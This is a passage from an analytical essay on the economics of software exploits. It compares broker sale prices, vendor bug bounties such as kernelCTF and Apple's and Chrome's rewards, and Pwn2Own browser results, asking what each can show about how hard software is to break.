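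The larger problem is that the two prices are for different things. The $20 million was for a full chain against a phone, and Williams sold components. Prosecutors have never said which products the components attack, so the components may not target phones at all. Trenchant sold its tools both whole and in parts. If a chain needs five components and each costs $500,000, a buyer has spent $2.5 million before anyone has made them work together. According to Ellis's own essay, a flaw, a component, a chain and access to a target are four different things with four different prices, which is a good reason not to divide one price by another.

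It is hard to tell from Williams's sales what an honest seller would have got for the same items. Some of his circumstances would have lowered the price. He had paid nothing to develop the code, so any price was a profit, and he could hardly offer it to governments that were already Trenchant's customers. His lawyer also said he chose the products "least likely to create harm", which may have meant the less valuable ones. But he was risking prison, which would have raised the price, and prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market.

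The eight contracts together were worth about a fifth of the $20 million maximum that Operation Zero advertised, so no single item can have sold for close to that amount. The case gives no reason to think that Operation Zero has ever paid $20 million for anything, and it can't be used to reliably estimate sale prices from other brokers' offers.

### Earlier sales

The first detailed account of a sale came from a seller, the security researcher Charlie Miller, who described two attempts in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007). *Now you can SELL security flaw* (Greenberg, 2007) reports that he found a flaw in a common type of server software in the summer of 2005 and offered it to a US government agency five months later. He asked for $80,000, and the man on the phone agreed at once, which suggests that Miller could have asked for more.

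Miller had little information for setting a price. One published guide at the time was a security firm's offer of $16,000 to $24,000 for flaws in widely used server programs. The $80,000 price turned out to depend on the exploit working on a particular version of Linux, and he settled for $50,000. Another agency had offered him $10,000. Prices for this one flaw therefore varied eightfold, from $10,000 to $80,000.

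His second attempt, with a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, went worse. The Register's *Zero-day sales not 'fair'* (2007) reported that he thought a company might pay $20,000 and a government agency perhaps $50,000, but the best he could get was $12,000. Microsoft fixed the flaw before he could close the deal. Lists of sale prices leave out failed sales like this one, so they overstate what a seller can expect to earn.

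The next batch of prices comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used them that year to reconstruct the company's purchases, and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the results. Hacking Team bought three exploits for Adobe Flash from a Russian developer, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 between 2013 and 2015. It paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows privilege escalation exploit that its broker had priced at $150,000.

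These purchases are a better test of the gap between offers and sales than the Williams case, because they can be compared with Zerodium's November 2015 price list for similar products. Toropov got about half of the $80,000 maximum that Zerodium was offering for a Flash exploit. Hacking Team had paid almost exactly the $80,000 that Zerodium offered for an Adobe Reader exploit, and nearly double its $50,000 maximum for a privilege escalation exploit.

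Some of this is because the buyers were different. Zerodium's list shows what a broker would pay a researcher, whereas the $95,000 is what a customer paid a broker. The Flash sales were also non-exclusive, while Zerodium insisted on exclusivity. Neither these three comparisons nor the Williams case supports the compilation's rule of thumb that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised maximum, though it may be right on average.

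In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000, according to a 2021 Washington Post report, for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. The seller was Azimuth Security, one of the two firms that later became Trenchant. Zerodium's regular offer for a remote iPhone chain was $500,000 at the time, the best-known public price. The FBI paid almost twice that for a tool that required physical access to the phone. It was also in a hurry, because it was fighting Apple publicly in court over the same phone. The price therefore reflects the FBI's situation at least as much as the iPhone's security.

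### What the price covers

Two interview studies from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describe what these buyers were paying for besides the discovery of a flaw. For the 2025 study, DeSombre Bernsen consulted about thirty people, including founders of exploit firms and government officials who buy from them. The interviewees estimated that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. For one engineer at $300,000 a year, that work costs $150,000 to $450,000.

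Much of the work on an exploit goes into making it reliable. A failed exploit can leave traces that alert the target, so cautious buyers test how often it fails and how many versions of the product it works on. Miller lost $30,000 of his $80,000 over the version of Linux, which gives a rough idea of what this reliability is worth. While testing goes on, the vendor may find and patch the flaw, and if a competitor does the testing, it may steal the exploit.

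When a buyer pays in instalments, the contract price can overstate what the seller expects to receive. Hacking Team paid Toropov half of the $45,000 at the start and a quarter in each of the next two months. Suppose a patch would end the payments and has a 10% chance of arriving each month. He can then expect $22,500, plus 90% of $11,250, plus 81% of $11,250, or about $41,700. If Adobe starts patching faster and the chance rises to 30%, the expected amount drops to about $35,900, while the contract price stays at $45,000. Maintenance can cost extra, and Williams was to receive further payments for any updates to his first item.

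How an exploit's price relates to its cost depends partly on whether the sale is exclusive. Toropov was free to sell each Flash exploit again. If he found three buyers at $39,000, he could have spent up to $117,000 on it and still broken even, so the price in any one email may be well below what the exploit cost him. Exclusivity can also lose a seller unrelated business, which the seller has to make up for somewhere. DeSombre Bernsen heard that some US agencies object even to a supplier selling the same exploit to another agency, and that some sellers avoid offering other agencies different products for fear of upsetting an existing customer.

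Yet no buyer can be sure that an exploit is exclusive. Two researchers may find the same flaw independently, and the buyer has only the seller's word that nobody has resold it. Whatever Williams promised, Trenchant still had copies of everything he sold. He kept selling even after he found that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero.

The price also depends on middlemen. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market may sell a bug for $100,000 that the final customer buys for $750,000 to $1 million. People from the trade, at roundtables held for *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), put each broker's markup at 10–15% per onward sale. Former brokers quoted by Ellis reported similar commissions of about 15–17%.

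These accounts are difficult to reconcile. At 15% per sale, three brokers would raise a $100,000 price to about $152,000, and it would take fifteen to raise it above $750,000. Either some middlemen take far more than they admit, or most of the increase pays for turning a bug into a tested and supported product, and probably both are true. Resellers of finished spyware can charge more than 15%. In Ghana, one bought the Pegasus phone spyware for $5.5 million and sold it to a government agency for $8 million, a markup of 45%.

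The route an exploit takes to its buyer can change its price severalfold, regardless of how secure the software is. Roberts and colleagues could not determine how much of the intermediaries' markup is included in published price lists.

### Why the known sales do not form a series

The table puts the main documented sales in order. The 2012 iPhone sale is one that the grugq brokered for a 15% commission.

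| Date | What was sold | Buyer | Price | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Exploit for server software on Linux | US agency | $50,000 | Seller's account |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | US government contractor | $250,000 | Broker's account |
| 2013–15 | Three Flash exploits, non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $45,000, $40,000, $39,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Windows privilege escalation, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
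| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $80,500 | Leaked emails |
| 2016 | Passcode bypass for an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 | Press report |
| April 2022 | Trenchant Item 1 | Operation Zero | $240,000 (contract) | Prosecution |
| December 2023 | Trenchant Item 2 | Operation Zero | $2 million (contract) | Prosecution |
| June 2025 | Trenchant Item 8 | Operation Zero | $500,000 (contract) | Prosecution |

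These sales can show almost any trend, depending on which ones are compared. Prices rose by about 23% a year from Miller's sale to Item 2, by about 13% a year from Miller's sale to Item 8, and by 38% a year between the two iPhone sales. The Williams contracts are the most informative comparison because the seller, the buyer and the source of the code stayed the same. Even there, the price rose more than eightfold in twenty months and then fell by three quarters in the next eighteen, presumably because the items were so different.

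The Flash sales come closest to a real price series, with one seller, one buyer and one product over three years. But the 13% drop in price could mean that Flash was getting easier to exploit, or that Toropov was giving a regular customer a discount.

More data of the same kind would be of limited help, because it would still leave out careful buyers and sellers, who probably trade the most valuable chains. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* attributes the public prices to lapses in operational security (OPSEC): "What we see is what failed at OPSEC." Some purchases also have no price per exploit. DeSombre Bernsen was told of government customers who bought a firm's entire catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted.

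A usable price series would need one buyer's complete records over many years, including the target, version, exclusivity and support terms of every purchase, and the deals that fell through. The Hacking Team emails show that such records exist, but they cover only a few years of one mid-sized company's purchases. A large broker or an intelligence agency could compile a much better series from its own files but has strong reasons not to publish it.

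Even without a trend, a single sale can set Schechter's upper bound on the cost of breaking a product. In 2015, for example, $39,000 bought a working Flash exploit. But setting the bound requires knowing which product the exploit attacked, and nobody outside the case knows that for the Williams items. Although their prices are the best documented in the record, they don't give an upper bound for any particular product.

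## Vendor rewards as a test of strength

Software vendors buy exploits too, through reward programmes (bug bounties) that pay outsiders to report flaws. These programmes come closest to Schechter's procedure for a lower bound, in which a vendor advertises a price and treats a lack of sellers as a sign of strength. Google's kernelCTF is a particularly good test case because it pays for working exploits against fixed targets and then publishes them.

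### How kernelCTF works

The programme covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. Google started it in 2020 as kCTF, a test of its service for running software in isolated containers, and relaunched the kernel part as kernelCTF in June 2023. CTF stands for "capture the flag". Google puts a secret, the flag, on a machine. Participants log in as ordinary users and prove they have broken in by reading the flag.

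Under Google's rules, someone who captures the flag with an unpatched flaw first sends only the flag and a digital fingerprint of the exploit, which establishes the claim without revealing the details. The participant then has seven days to report the flaw to the kernel's developers. After the patch and the public disclosure, Google recommends waiting another 30 days before publishing the exploit with a full explanation. Google pays only after the exploit is published. Flaws that have already been patched also qualify if they can still be exploited on a target, but participants skip the first stage for these.

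Google offers rewards for exploits against three targets. Under the rules for version 6.1 of the kernel, an exploit for the current long-term release earns $21,337. Google adds $10,000 if the exploit works in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it doesn't need user namespaces (a feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users), and $20,000 if it uses a zero-day, for a maximum of $71,337. The second target, the system that runs Google's containers, pays $21,000, or $10,500 if the exploit relies on user namespaces or the io_uring component. The third target runs Google's experimental mitigations.

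### Rewards and results by year

| Date | Maximum reward | Results Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $50,337 | – |
| February 2022 | $91,337 | 9 submissions, $175,000 paid in three months |
| August 2022 | $133,337 | – |
| June 2023 | $133,337 | 42 exploits, $1.8 million paid since 2020 |

The maximum reward rose to more than two and a half times its original level in nine months, but Google never said this was because the kernel had become harder to exploit. Google (2021) tripled the rewards because so much of the internet depends on the kernel. Google (2022) raised them again to match what researchers expected to be paid. The August 2022 increase was for attacks on the newest kernel and on the new mitigations.

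Higher rewards did not bring in exploits faster. Google received about three submissions a month in the first period and at most two a month in the next sixteen months. One reason may be that in February 2022 it limited rewards for already patched flaws to one per software version. The current rules also give the main reward only to the first submission for each long-term release. A new release arrives every two to four weeks, so this target can produce only 13 to 26 paid exploits a year. That total might not change even if the number of people holding a working exploit doubled.

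The most useful finding was about what the exploits targeted, not their price. Google (2023) reported that 60% of submissions in the year to June 2023 exploited io_uring, a fairly new component that speeds up reading and writing data. Google paid about $1 million for these exploits alone. Every submission that got past the experimental mitigations also used an io_uring flaw. Google then disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and blocked Android apps from using it, according to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*.

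Closing off the most popular route probably raised the cost of an attack. But the 60% figure may overstate how weak io_uring was compared with the rest of the kernel. Once a few people had earned rewards by exploiting it, others had good reason to learn the same component, and every exploit they published made the next one easier.

### Putting a price on a mitigation

In August 2022 Google offered an extra $21,000 to anyone who could "clearly" bypass its experimental mitigations, as Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* reported. Google hoped to learn how hard the mitigations were to bypass. "We don't care about vulnerabilities; we care about exploits," said Eduardo Vela of Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*.

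The hardened target is well designed for this because Google updates it much less often than the others, so it still contains flaws that have been patched elsewhere. Participants can pick a known flaw and spend nearly all their effort on bypassing the mitigation. Suppose a researcher already has an exploit for the ordinary kernel, and her time is worth $6,000 a week. If the bypass takes three weeks, it costs her $18,000, so the extra $21,000 is worth pursuing. If Google improves the mitigation so that the bypass takes ten weeks, it costs her $60,000 and she doesn't attempt it. In principle, Google could use Schechter's rising reward to find the price of bypassing each version.

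Teams have claimed the rewards. In *One shot, Triple kill*, Kim, Lee and Yun describe how their university team beat all three targets in 2023 with a single flaw that had already been patched. In 2025 the team Crusaders of Rust beat all three with one zero-day and earned $82,000, according to *Exploiting the CVE-2025-21756 1-day vulnerability*, a digest of kernel research. That fits the published rates. A reliable zero-day that needs user namespaces earns $51,337 on the first target, $10,500 on the second and $21,000 for the mitigations, a total of $82,837.

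Quang Le of the security firm Calif exploited a later version of the hardened target. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* explains that the flaw he used had been in the kernel's network packet code since 2005. The mitigations therefore had weaknesses that didn't depend on io_uring.

These claims suggest that a skilled person could bypass the mitigations for roughly $21,000 of extra work, but this upper bound is looser than Schechter's. He assumed that a criminal could buy the same exploit at the same price. A student who accepts $21,000 from Google might have done $40,000 worth of work, because she also gets a conference talk and a better chance of a job. She might also refuse to sell to a criminal at any price. Once her technique is published, the next attacker can copy it and spend less, even though the mitigation hasn't changed.

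### Apple's and Chrome's top awards

In October 2025 Apple announced that it was raising its top award from $1 million to $2 million for a zero-click exploit chain comparable to commercial spyware. Apple adds 50% for flaws in test versions of its software and 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. Both bonuses together bring the award to $5 million.

Apple gave hardening as a reason for raising its rewards. It said that defences such as Memory Integrity Enforcement had made working exploits "much more challenging and time-consuming" to develop, so it had to pay more to keep researchers interested. Apple's opinion is informed, because it employs people who attack its products for a living, but the reward is not an independent measurement of how hard those exploits are to develop.

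The amounts on the new list depend on which attacks worry Apple as well as on how difficult those attacks are. Apple quadrupled the maximum for one-click chains, from $250,000 to $1 million, but only doubled it for zero-click ones. It also cut rewards for kinds of attack that it seldom sees in practice.

By October 2025 Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each. It mentioned "multiple" awards of $500,000 and none above that, so probably nobody had earned the old $1 million maximum.

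Chrome's top award is $250,000 for a full chain. The security company XBOW won the first one under the April 2026 rules, with a chain it built in six days that August with the help of AI agents. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that such a chain used to take four people six to nine months. At $300,000 a year per person, that comes to $600,000–900,000, far more than the reward. XBOW needed one researcher and about $40,000 of computing, according to a company press release that Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) carried. The full cost was higher, since XBOW had also built its tools and spent two months on an earlier submission.

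If Dolan-Gavitt's estimate is right, a $250,000 reward could have gone unclaimed for years because the work cost more than that. The reward was still $250,000 when XBOW claimed it, but the attacker's tools had improved. Any lower bound on the attacker's cost that Google might have inferred from the lack of earlier claims was therefore out of date, even if Chrome was no weaker.

Google may also limit how many of these awards it pays. Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026), a Brazilian news report, puts the limit at four a year. If that is correct, a lack of claims after the fourth award in a year is not evidence of how secure Chrome is.

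### What an unclaimed reward proves

Apple now offers $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that checks downloaded software, if the bypass works without any action by the user. It offers $1 million for a demonstration of broad unauthorised access to iCloud. It has never received either, so the tenfold difference presumably reflects the far greater damage that a break-in at iCloud would do.

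An unclaimed reward is stronger evidence of security when a successful finder would be more likely to claim it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that somebody could break a product for less than the reward. If such a person would have a 90% chance of claiming the reward within a year, a year without claims lowers the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If the chance of claiming it were 30%, the estimate would fall only to about 41%.

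For phones and browsers, the second case is probably closer to the truth, because brokers advertise higher prices than vendors do. In early 2026, Crowdfense's top iPhone offer was three and a half times Apple's maximum reward before bonuses, and its offer for desktop Chrome was six times Google's. Many researchers would never sell to a broker, but if nobody claims Apple's $2 million reward, that could mean either that nobody can break an iPhone for that amount or that all the exploits go to governments.

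Finders can also bypass a vendor's reward program without selling to a government. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher describes finding a kernel zero-day with AI help and adapting the exploit for TyphoonPwn, a hacking contest. Google does not treat a flaw as a zero-day in kernelCTF if the finder has already reported it to another contest, so the researcher has to choose between the two.

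The terms also deter some people. A kernelCTF participant has to publish the exploit and wait at least a month for the money. In its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google calls private disclosure of Chrome flaws through brokers "against the spirit of the program". Apple has made its terms more attractive. Researchers can now capture flags built into its operating systems to show exactly how much control an exploit gives, and Apple approves payment before it has fixed the flaw.

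Finally, perhaps very few people could claim the reward, because doing so requires both the skills to break iCloud and a willingness to spend months on an attempt that may earn nothing.

KernelCTF can rule out several of these explanations because it offers similar rewards on similar terms for related targets. If participants claimed the reward for every new long-term release but never claimed the one for the hardened target in two years, they would clearly know about the programme, accept its terms and have the skill to attack a kernel. The mitigations would then be the most likely reason for the lack of claims. Apple and Chrome could run the same test by paying for exploits against two versions of a product, one with a new mitigation and one without.

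### AI-assisted reports in 2026

AI tools have made it easy to produce bug reports, both good and bad. By March 2026, the Chrome team had received more reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google's own AI tools were also finding flaws. Two Chrome releases that year fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

That spring Google cut the base reward for a memory safety flaw in Chrome to $500, and some rewards fell to a tenth of their former level, as SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported. Google wanted short reports with proof that a bug existed, since its own tools could now write the explanations. It kept the $250,000 reward for a full exploit chain and raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, as part of a shift towards flaws that AI tools find harder to detect. In October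 it raised the Chrome base reward to $2,000 and introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026).

Google's reluctance to pay outsiders for bugs it was about to find itself explains these changes better than a change in Chrome's strength does. If the rewards measured strength, Chrome would have become several times easier to attack in the spring and four times harder by October. Google expected its total payments for the year to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts a lasting split in which unverified reports become cheaper while well-documented findings and complete exploit chains keep their value, which would make a single "price of a Chrome bug" even less meaningful than it is now.

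In March 2026, Mozilla restricted its top award for Firefox to attacks that take over the browser's main process, as Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains. Flaws in the graphics code would no longer count as full escapes from the sandbox. Any later drop in claims for the top award would be partly due to the new definition.

Other programmes closed or restricted entry. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bounty in January 2026. The bounty platform Cantina began asking for deposits, and its larger rival HackerOne introduced a requirement based on researchers' past reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) studies how such barriers affect vendors' profits. In October Google's open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google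 praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

A lack of reports while a programme is paused is no evidence that the software is secure. Requiring a deposit or a track record also weakens the evidence, though less obviously, because a newcomer with a real exploit may not bother to report it. But AI also greatly increases the number of searchers on programmes that stay open. The security firm Nebusec reported in *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) that its AI pipeline had found more than 300 kernel bugs and won several kernelCTF rewards within a few months. If a reward stays unclaimed while dozens of such pipelines search the same code, a lack of searching is a less likely explanation.

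## Browsers at the Pwn2Own contest

Hacking contests make failed attempts easier to count, because the organiser publishes a schedule of who will attack what and then announces each result. Outsiders can't tell how many people tried for an unclaimed reward from Google or Apple. The best-known contest, Pwn2Own, began in 2007 and now runs two or three times a year. It got its name because anyone who could "pwn" (hack) a laptop originally got to own it. The organiser is the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. Web browsers have been targets from the start, and defenders cite the failed attempts as a sign that browsers are getting stronger.

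### The rules

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for the May 2026 contest in Berlin required contestants to register a week ahead and name their targets, and they could enter each target only once. The browsers were fully patched and mostly in their default configuration. ZDI drew the order of the attempts at random. Each contestant had three tries of ten minutes, all within half an hour, and could use some of that time to repair a failing exploit. The exploit had to work without help once started.

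The time limit applies to running an exploit, so contest times don't measure how long an exploit took to build. In 2014 a Chinese team hacked Safari in 20 seconds. Charlie Miller, the researcher who had sold a server exploit to a US agency, won in 2009 with a Safari exploit that ran in minutes. He stressed afterwards that it had taken him many days to develop.

ZDI sets the prizes in advance. In 2026 an exploit that escaped the sandbox of Chrome or Edge earned $175,000, or $125,000 if it did so through a flaw in the Windows kernel. One that took over only the renderer, the confined process that handles web pages, earned $75,000. Safari's prizes also ran from $75,000 to $175,000, while Firefox's were $50,000 for the renderer and $100,000 for an escape.

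Only the first success against a target earns the full prize. Five contestants broke Windows 11 in Berlin, for $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500, so someone who drew a late slot could earn a quarter as much as the first winner for similar work. ZDI also pays less for a "collision", where the vendor or ZDI already knew about the flaw. One team broke Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with a known bug and got $20,000 instead of $40,000. Winners must give ZDI the exploit and a paper explaining it, and ZDI passes the details to the vendor.

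### Results since 2007

The table covers the spring contests up to 2022 that have documented browser results. The last browser column shows Internet Explorer until 2015 and Edge from 2016. A dash means that the browser was not a target or that its result is undocumented.

| Year | Chrome | Safari | Firefox | Internet Explorer / Edge | Known prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | win | – | – | $10,000 |
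| 2008 | – | win | – | – | $10,000 |
| 2009 | no win | 2 wins | win | win | $5,000 |
| 2010 | no win | win | win | win | $10,000 |
| 2011 | 3 registered, no win | win | no win | win | – |
| 2012 | win | no win | win | win | – |
| 2013 | win | no entry | win | win | $100,000 (Chrome) |
| 2014 | 2 wins | win | 4 wins | 2 wins | $50,000–100,000 |
| 2015 | win | win | win | win | $225,000 for one man's three browsers |
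| 2016 | win | win | not offered | win | – |
| 2017 | 1 entry, failed | win | win | win | – |
| 2018 | no entry | win | win | win | – |
| 2019 | – | – | win | win | $40,000–50,000 |
| 2020 | no win | win | no win | no win | – |
| 2021 | win | win | – | win | – |
| 2022 | – | win | win | – | – |

Chrome got its reputation from its first three years as a target. Nobody hacked it in 2009, when a browser exploit earned $5,000, or in 2010, when one earned $10,000. Three entrants registered to attack it in 2011, but none succeeded, and no teams turned up on the last day. The French security firm Vupen broke Chrome in 2012, and somebody broke it at every spring contest until 2016.

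Chrome probably did not become weaker in 2012. Its early record shows at most that nobody who could hack it wanted to do so for $10,000. By 2013 the prize was $100,000, twenty times the 2009 amount, and the winning team from MWR Labs combined a flaw in the browser with one in the Windows kernel.

Records of bugs per win are incomplete for these years. Contestants in 2015 used four bugs in Internet Explorer, three in Firefox, two in Safari and one in Chrome, but also five in Windows. Every winning entry in March 2016 got around the sandbox through flaws in the operating system, so a browser's record depended partly on how secure Windows or macOS was. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019 Day Two Results* (2019), Arthur Gerkis won $50,000 for taking over Edge with one bug in the renderer and another to get past the sandbox.

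Better records exist for the most recent contests with browser targets.

| Contest | Browser | Entries | Wins | Failed | Withdrawn | Bugs per win | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver 2024 | Chrome | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1–2 | $60,000 alone, $42,500–85,000 with Edge |
| Vancouver 2024 | Edge | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1–2 | shared with Chrome |
| Vancouver 2024 | Safari | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $60,000 |
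| Vancouver 2024 | Firefox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Berlin 2025 | Firefox | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | $50,000 each |
| Berlin 2025 | Chrome, Safari, Edge | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Berlin 2026 | Edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $175,000 |
| Berlin 2026 | Safari | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Berlin 2026 | Firefox | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Berlin 2026 | Chrome | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |

Manfred Paul hacked all four browsers in two days at the 2024 contest. In *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024*, ZDI's Dustin Childs (2024) describes Paul's Safari exploit, which combined a memory flaw with a bypass of pointer authentication, Apple's check for tampered addresses. Paul then used a single bug against both Chrome and Edge, which share most of their code. On the second day he escaped Firefox's sandbox with two bugs, bringing his winnings to $202,500. Seunghyun Lee, of the Korean university KAIST, hacked Chrome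 twice. Edouard Bochin and Tao Yan of Palo Alto Networks hacked Chrome and Edge with what Childs called a novel technique for defeating the hardening of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Nobody has tried to hack Chrome in Berlin since. CSO Online reported that Firefox was the only browser attacked in 2025, and both attacks succeeded.

### Berlin 2026

The May 2026 contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 49 scheduled entries, of which only six targeted browsers and none targeted Chrome.

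Orange Tsai, of the Taiwanese firm DEVCORE, had the only success. He chained four bugs to escape Edge's sandbox and won $175,000. Childs describes them as logic bugs, mistakes in what a program allows rather than in how it handles memory, so mitigations against memory corruption do little to stop them.

The other five browser entries targeted only the renderer. Yan and Bochin, who had beaten Chrome and Edge in 2024 and Firefox in 2025, could not get their Safari exploit to work in the time allowed. A second pair withdrew their Safari entry. A contestant from Viettel Cyber Security failed against Firefox, and two others withdrew their Firefox entries.

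One success in six is low for this contest, where 35 of the 43 entries against other products worked on stage, counting those that used known bugs. Browsers look harder to break than AI coding tools or Nvidia's software, but the Firefox entries had problems before the contest began.

ZDI turned away researchers with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration, and ZDI could not fit them all into three days of live attempts. Childs blamed the surge on researchers using AI tools to find bugs and write the paperwork. One unverified count put the number turned away above 150. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryotkak, had spent three weeks trying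 to register.

Another researcher, who goes by ggwhyp, had a full exploit chain against Firefox on Windows. After ZDI rejected the entry, ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla. On May 12, two days before the contest, Mozilla (2026) released a new version of Firefox that fixed five flaws, and it credited ggwhyp with reporting four of them, including a sandbox escape. Childs told Security Point Break that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries".

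The official results for Pwn2Own 2026 list three entries against Firefox and no wins, although at least one person could take over a Windows computer through Firefox that month. A full exploit chain would have qualified for the $100,000 prize if ggwhyp had got a slot.

### Why a browser can go unbroken

In May 2026, Pwn2Own offered at most $175,000 for a Chrome exploit, along with a trophy and publicity. Google itself paid $250,000 for a full exploit chain. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* adds that Google offered a bonus of up to $250,128 for bypassing MiraclePtr, one of Chrome's memory defences. A researcher willing to sell to a broker could hope for far more than either of Google's rewards.

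At Pwn2Own in 2012, Vupen showed that it could break out of Chrome's sandbox but refused to explain how, saying it would sell the information. Google had already withdrawn its sponsorship because the rules did not require winners to reveal their methods in full. The organisers replied that nobody would attack Chrome if full disclosure were required. Google ran a rival contest, Pwnium, and paid two people $60,000 each for exploits that escaped the sandbox. Counting only Pwn2Own results gives one successful attack on Chrome that year instead of three.

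The pool of contestants can also shrink. Researchers from the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent both hacked Chrome in 2016, and Qihoo 360 took the top prize in 2017. China barred its researchers from the 2018 contest. ZDI's awards fell from $833,000 in 2017 to $267,000 at the spring 2018 contest, and nobody signed up to attack Chrome, although it carried the same prize as Edge. Chrome's security may have improved that year, but the lack of entries doesn't show that it did, because some of the researchers best able to attack it were barred.

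Chinese researchers took their work to contests in China, first the Tianfu Cup and later the Matrix Cup. Uren (2025), in *Small Beer Surveillance Firms Escape Crackdown, for Now*, reports that the 2024 Matrix Cup had a prize pool of $2.75 million, while Pwn2Own paid out $1.1 million in Vancouver that year. The Matrix Cup's chairman, Qihoo 360 founder Zhou Hongyi, said the results would stay in China for the state to use. He complained that prizes at Western contests had not matched the value of what Chinese researchers handed over. "I think the Americans were getting our services for free," he said. The host's account of the Matrix Cup did not name the products that contestants broke, so outsiders cannot add those results to the Pwn2Own record. According to a headline in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), China has revived the Tianfu Cup under increased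 secrecy.

A patch released just before the contest can make months of preparation useless. Microsoft fixed several flaws in Edge shortly before the 2018 contest, and many teams withdrew. Apple released sixteen patches for Safari and its engine nine days before the 2010 contest, but Miller still hacked Safari. Fixing a bug that a contestant was about to use makes the browser safer, but how much safer depends on how many similar bugs are left. If a browser has 50 exploitable flaws and the vendor happens to fix the three that contestants have prepared to use, no one will hack the browser at the contest, but attackers can still use the other 47 flaws.

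Contestants also withdraw for reasons that outsiders can't check. In 2011, Sam Thomas pulled out of an attempt on Firefox because his exploit was unstable. The largest withdrawal was a $1 million entry against WhatsApp in October 2025, at a contest in Ireland that had WhatsApp's owner, Meta, as a partner. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that the whole event paid out $1,024,750 for 73 zero-days, so that single prize would have nearly doubled the total. A SecurityWeek headline said that the withdrawal led to only low-risk bugs being disclosed to Meta. The entrants probably never had an exploit worth $1 million, but someone who had one and preferred to sell it would also have disclosed only the minor bugs.

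Under the 2026 rules, a contestant who withdraws after the contest has begun loses half the points that the entry would have earned towards the overall title. Withdrawing a Firefox renderer exploit loses the contestant 2.5 points but no money. A contestant therefore risks little by registering an unfinished exploit in the hope of completing it in time, and some withdrawals presumably mean only that the exploit was not finished.

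Changes to the categories make it hard to compare years. ZDI left Firefox out in 2016 to focus on browsers that had made serious security improvements in the previous year. A chart of successful attacks would show Firefox improving that year, even though the organisers thought it had not improved enough to include. Childs (2026) writes in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that ZDI also brought back the renderer-only category "a couple of years ago". That would be around 2024, when Chrome was hacked four times, and the results describe none of those attacks as a sandbox escape. The MWR team in 2013 had to escape the sandbox as well, so Chrome's 2024 results are not evidence that it had become easier to hack. Similarly, one bug was enough for Edge's renderer in 2024 and the 2026 attack on Edge used four, but this is not evidence that Edge became four times harder to hack.

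The results also depend on the rules for reusing bugs. In 2024 contestants could use one bug against both Chrome and Edge and win prizes for both. The 2026 rules allowed each vulnerability only once across the whole contest, and the prizes for the two browsers were the same. A researcher who found a flaw in code the two browsers share had to choose one target, so a successful attack on Edge could have been made against Chrome instead. It is not public whether any of Orange Tsai's four bugs also affected Chrome.

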